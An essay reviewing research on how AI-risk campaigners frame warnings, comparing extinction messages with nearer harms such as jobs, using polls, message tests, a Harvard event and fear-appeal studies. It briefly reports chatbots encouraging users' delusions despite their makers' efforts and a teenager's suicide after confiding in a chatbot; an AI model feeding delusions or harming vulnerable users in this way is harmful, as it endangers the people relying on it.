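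The threshold makes that less impressive than it sounds. American economic output is about $30 trillion a year, so unemployment would qualify as a catastrophe if it cost the country a third of one per cent of annual output. A million deaths is far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of harm may not be equivalent and that experts may have pictured different harms. The five-year limit also excludes any disaster an expert expects in the 2030s.

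The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new precautions were taken. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an event that could be far less deadly at only 62% by the end of 2050. Many of the 24 risks overlap, which lowers the combined figure. But the experts may also have overstated each risk because they rated them one at a time, much as members of the public express concern about almost every danger a pollster mentions.

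## How those who warn have replied, and which replies persuade

When people who warn of extinction are asked about jobs, some set the question aside and return to extinction, while others agree that both dangers matter and explain how they differ. Campaigners increasingly raise jobs themselves before anyone asks, or have someone the audience already likes deliver the warning. Researchers and campaigners have tested parts of these approaches, but mostly one at a time and on different audiences.

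### Returning to extinction

In a short example from *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary, the director, Daniel Roher, suggests to Eliezer Yudkowsky that he fears the collapse of humanity. "Well, not the collapse, the abrupt extermination," Yudkowsky replies in the clip, which accompanies Shapira's interview with two people involved in the film. Yudkowsky rejected the milder word, although Roher hadn't redirected him to a nearer-term harm.

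Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares is slightly more willing to acknowledge nearer concerns. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, he says society faces interesting and important questions about how to live with chatbots. "But superintelligence is a different ball game," he continues, and he calls for a global ban on developing it.

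Soares also uses a nearer-term harm as evidence for his warning. He cites cases in which chatbots have encouraged people's delusions, but says it would be "sort of silly" to conclude from bad effects like these that AI is bad, since it has good effects too. His point is that nobody wanted this behaviour. Asked what to tell someone who shows symptoms of psychosis, a chatbot will recommend sleep, and its makers have tried to stop it from feeding delusions, yet in real conversations it may do so anyway. Soares takes this as a sign that training produces drives nobody intended, which would be lethal in a far more capable system. He can therefore answer an interviewer's question about chatbots and mental health and explain the risk of extinction in the same reply.

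Greenberg objected that newer models behave much better than older ones, so the companies' methods seem to be working. Soares replied that we would see this improvement whether or not the models had the right goals. He gave the example of early humans, who had more surviving children as they became cleverer, though nobody watching them could have guessed that their descendants would invent birth control. In his view, only the unusual cases where a model goes badly wrong help us tell whether models have the right goals. This is a serious argument, but it took him several minutes to make, and few television interviewers would give him that long.

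### Granting both dangers

Geoffrey Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 extinction statement, which called for the risk to be a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". This wording doesn't claim that AI matters most, but it compares extinction with other catastrophes and doesn't mention jobs or bias. Hinton separately told CNN that his worries were "different" from Timnit Gebru's, and Max Tegmark has said that he supports more work on both extinction risk and nearer harms.

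Most Americans who have seen the statement agree with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 voters agreed, although only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did the following year. Another survey, by the research group Rethink Priorities, found 59% agreement. The group's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems deserved priority, often because they were more imminent. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% thought AI would remain under human control. So some people took even this careful sentence as a request to put AI ahead of problems they cared about more.

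Soares thinks that people who try to sound balanced understate the danger. He told Greenberg that Hinton usually gives a figure of at least 10% but has said his personal estimate is closer to 50%, and that Hinton lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. Soares sees this as part of a wider problem, in which "a lot of people have very dire concerns" and nobody says so bluntly. But considering well-informed colleagues' views is also sensible when forecasting, and a listener can't tell from the lower number whether Hinton is being tactful or modest about his own judgement.

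### Changing the messenger

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, pays YouTube creators to discuss the subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on the group's own channel in 2025 and 2026 received just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million. A ControlAI-sponsored episode of the popular science show SciShow received 1.8 million. "There's this massive awareness gap with the public," said Andrea Miotti, the group's founder. For the previous ten years, wealthy donors had mostly funded efforts to persuade elite institutions. Familiar presenters reached far more people than the group's own channel did, but view counts don't measure how many viewers changed their minds.

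*The AI Doc* also moves from a question about family life to extinction, as Hinton's interview with Nicholas Thompson did from a question about college. In the film, Roher says that his wife is six months pregnant and asks whether this is a terrible time to have a child. Tristan Harris says he knows people who work on AI risk and don't expect their children to make it to high school. Harris, who previously appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media, told Shapira that the new film was for "a more mass audience". He wanted it to reach people in places such as Kentucky and Kansas, who know AI mainly as a blinking cursor that helps them.

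Ted Tremper, one of the producers, says that his father leaned forward while watching and "fully got it". Shapira is less confident. He worries that people hear such discussions, say it's all food for thought and walk away, and that their concern then "kind of dissipates". Tremper is describing only one viewer, and we can't learn from either man's impression what viewers do a month later.

### Eighteen messages about AI

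The most developed argument for beginning with nearer harms comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who think that three years of warnings about extinction have failed to produce a public movement. They argue that campaigns "must begin with harms that people already perceive as relevant", and they blame three psychological barriers:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** People defend themselves against reminders that they will die, so they may dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" soon after it catches their attention.
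- **Exponential growth bias.** People underestimate how quickly repeated doubling adds up. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but few people would guess that. A story in which AI speeds up its own development therefore feels unrealistic.
- **The self-reference effect.** People engage more with information that they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has any experience of superintelligence.

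The explanation about death depends on terror management theory, for which the evidence is weak. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of these mechanisms affects how people respond to warnings about AI. They also discuss an awkward exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that frightened a large audience and is said to have influenced policy. They say the film had this effect because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many still remembered the bombing of European cities. If they are right, people can engage with a message about mass death when they have seen something like it happen.

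Trippenbach and colleagues' evidence from Google searches also concerns a real event. Searches for "AI extinction" rose when the 2023 statement came out, but from a very low base, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Both rose in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The researchers caution that searches are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political activity.

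In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. On average, a participant saw each message three or four times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, whereas a rating scale lets them give every message a high score.

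| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, with little difference between the three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, and strongest among Trump voters and the oldest participants |
| Inequality | More often among the least compelling, though people aged 25 to 34 liked it more |
| Mental health | Low because of one message about an AI therapist; the other two averaged around zero |
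| Existential risk | Lowest overall, and worst or second worst in most groups |

Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk came fourth of the six themes. This is good evidence that Americans found these three messages about extinction less compelling than those about jobs and children. The paper also calls existential risk "ineffective" as a theme, but a ranking can't establish that. If a message about jobs would persuade 22% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction 20%, extinction would still rank lower. Participants also only chose messages. Nobody asked them to sign a real petition, and no comparison group saw a message about something other than AI.

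The mental health result shows how much one badly chosen sentence can lower a whole theme's score, and three messages are not many to judge extinction by either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although such weapons could also kill enormous numbers of people. Perhaps vagueness about how everyone would die put people off, rather than the number of deaths.

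Focus groups also revealed a problem with the winning theme. People cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore win a contest like this one and still lead people to take a class rather than contact their senator.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners with a stake in the answer. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public over AI. One works for the agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they have no obvious wish to play down the risk of extinction. But they were also looking for a message that would build a movement, and their results support the strategy they recommend.

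### An evening at Harvard

Soares presented his argument to an audience at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about six percentage points, to 56.9%, although 61% of them gave the same answer both times.

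The people who had heard least about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the self-described experts changed their answers, so we can learn very little from their row. Among all participants, the share who strongly agreed with the 2023 statement rose from 73% to 85%, and people became more confident in their estimates.

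This is a better test of a direct warning than a comparison of single sentences, because people had an hour to consider the argument and hear objections. But they had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they started with much higher estimates than AI researchers give. The matched sample leaves out half of those who attended. There was no control group, so we can't separate the effect of Soares's argument from social pressure in the room where he had just made it. People reported their earlier familiarity only after the event, when an hour with an expert might have made them feel they had known less than they thought.

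Soares was also a co-author of *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, as was Kestin. The paper discloses most of these limitations. Its question asked participants to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates both before and after the event. Nobody contacted the participants again, so the increase may have been brief.

### When arguments have the opposite effect

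An experiment by AI Impacts produced almost the opposite of the Harvard result. The group surveyed about 570 people across four polls, including 500 in the main one. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or largely powerless, read one of eleven short texts (ten arguments and a control), and then gave a new estimate. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the first survey, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than raise them, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling.

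The researchers think this happened because they had listed counterarguments under each argument. The Harvard audience heard counterarguments too, but Soares was there to answer them. If that explains the difference, a warning may need someone to defend it, which would favour long interviews over leaflets and headlines. But the audiences were so different that other explanations are possible.

A longer text can change some opinions but not others. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects what people think of it, and found little immediate effect. They also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about severe dangers, and 97 passed a reading test. Afterwards these readers thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety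 testing. The data on safety testing were about 37 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they hadn't.

Participants' views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The result was inconclusive on whether people might lose control of AI, the subject closest to the usual warning. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about this before and after the reading, and 97 people may have been too few to detect a small effect. As in the Harvard study, they measured the change in a single session, without a control group.

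Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran the least demanding test. In his pilot experiment, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These answers are less reliable than measurements of people's views before and after, which the other studies used. People are often polite about what they have just read, and asking them how much they have changed encourages them to say that they have.

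### Why fear needs something to do

Doctors and public health officials have argued for decades about whether frightening people helps. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes a common theory called the extended parallel process model. According to this theory, people who hear a frightening message may respond to the danger by taking the recommended precaution, or respond only to their fear by resisting the message. They are more likely to take the precaution if they think it works and think they can do it.

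A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages generally changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, and had a larger effect when they also told people what they could do. *Misinformation lingers in memory* notes that these messages also seem to work better when they recommend doing something once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommend doing something repeatedly.

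*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing dispute over whether fear appeals work, in which critics argue that fear makes people defensive and helps only in very rare cases. In one study, pictures of sick children, intended to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. There is also much more evidence about what people say than about what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, adding a frightening message to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine.

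A warning about superintelligence is at a disadvantage here, because phoning a politician about AI hardly changes the caller's own chance of survival, whereas vaccinating a child protects that child. When Greenberg asked what listeners could do, Soares told them to call their representatives and to push back whenever somebody says that superintelligence is inevitable. He said a call might help because some elected officials have privately told him or others that they are worried, and they might say so publicly if they knew that voters agreed. Without that explanation, the suggested action seems far too small for the danger.

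This may also explain some of the questions about nearer harms. According to the theory, the audiences who asked Roman Yampolskiy about their jobs may have been managing their fear by changing the subject. But they may also have been looking for a danger they could do something about, since a person can at least plan a career. If so, ending the talk with a believable way to help prevent the catastrophe should lead to fewer questions about jobs and more about whom to contact. None of the experiments on AI messages described here tested this.

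### Whether to begin with jobs

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tried out a script that began with nearer harms and worked up to catastrophe. Separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women took part in dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends four steps:

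1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, with the July attack on Hugging Face as the example.
3. Future problems, including people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI that threatens humans by itself.
4. Specific government measures, such as testing by the Department of Energy and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

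In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says talk of future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering.

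Engagious presents this as support for the whole sequence. But the firm had planned from the start to win people's trust with current concerns before mentioning catastrophe, and that wasn't enough in the first round. The real incident, rather than the opening about jobs, seems to have made the difference. Neither round is reported to have begun with extinction, so the tests can't show that the order matters. The second script also differed in other ways. For example, it included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it called AI dehumanising instead of claiming that AI makes people dumber. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the research.

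Beginning with jobs gives speakers something to say to the many people who don't believe in superintelligence, and lets them answer the familiar question about nearer harms before anybody asks it. A speaker who thinks extinction risk can accumulate through smaller harms could also be describing the danger sincerely.

The main objection is that the audience may never get past the first step. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that a campaign about everyday harms could "stall at shallow interventions", such as age limits on chatbots, which might satisfy the public without helping to prevent a catastrophe. They hope that anger over chatbots and suicide will instead lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could later help with larger dangers. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually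 became a single cause. They admit that this wouldn't happen automatically, and that campaigners would have to keep connecting everyday harms to the larger dangers.

The policy Soares wants shows how difficult that could be. He told Greenberg that under a ban, companies could keep running their current models but not train new ones, and most consumers would barely notice. A translator who has already lost work to one of those models would gain nothing from the ban, though it might protect other people from more capable models. If she joined a campaign because of her job and then discovered that its organisers wanted to let companies keep running that model, she would have good reason to feel that they had raised jobs only to recruit her.

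Whether opening with a nearer harm is bait depends partly on what the speaker believes. Someone like Hinton, who worries about both unemployment and extinction, can begin with either without misleading anyone. A campaigner who cares only about extinction can be honest by saying so in the first minute, then explaining how the two are connected. Some listeners might leave at that point, but they would probably have left later anyway and complained of being misled.

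### Concern, support or action

These disagreements are hard to settle because the studies measure different things. Concern is the easiest of these to raise. In Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's experiments, a few headlines changed how people rated AI's dangers, and some people at Harvard changed their estimates after an hour with Soares. But concern can fade, and Jain found that believing AI could cause human extinction made almost no difference to whether voters treated AI as a leading issue.

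Support for policy seems closer to what campaigners want, but much of the public already supports regulation. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A message can't raise that figure much. Engagious found that people supported its six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Someone could therefore agree with every proposal in a script without accepting its warning.

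The choice of alternatives in a poll matters more when the policy is more drastic. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred it to mandatory safety standards. If a message about jobs increases support for standards while one about extinction increases support for a ban, the two would appear equally successful in answers to a general question about "regulation", though people who share Soares's view would not consider them so.

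The best way to test whether AI warnings should begin with jobs would be to measure what people do several months later. Researchers could randomly assign people to hear about jobs alone, extinction alone, or jobs followed by extinction, with a control group hearing about something unrelated. Half of each group that heard about AI would also learn what they could do about it. Three or six months later, the researchers would ask everyone what they thought the country's biggest problems were, without mentioning AI. They would also find out who had contacted a politician or joined a group.

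Such a study would be expensive, which may be why campaigners usually measure concern instead. If 2% of people contacted a politician after one message and 3% after another, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Each group would be more than three times the size of Trippenbach and colleagues' whole sample. The researchers would also have to record what people asked for, because a campaign about superintelligence would have failed if it produced a thousand calls about retraining. They could also tell participants at the end that the campaign's main purpose was to prevent extinction, and see how many of those who had heard only about jobs still wanted to help.
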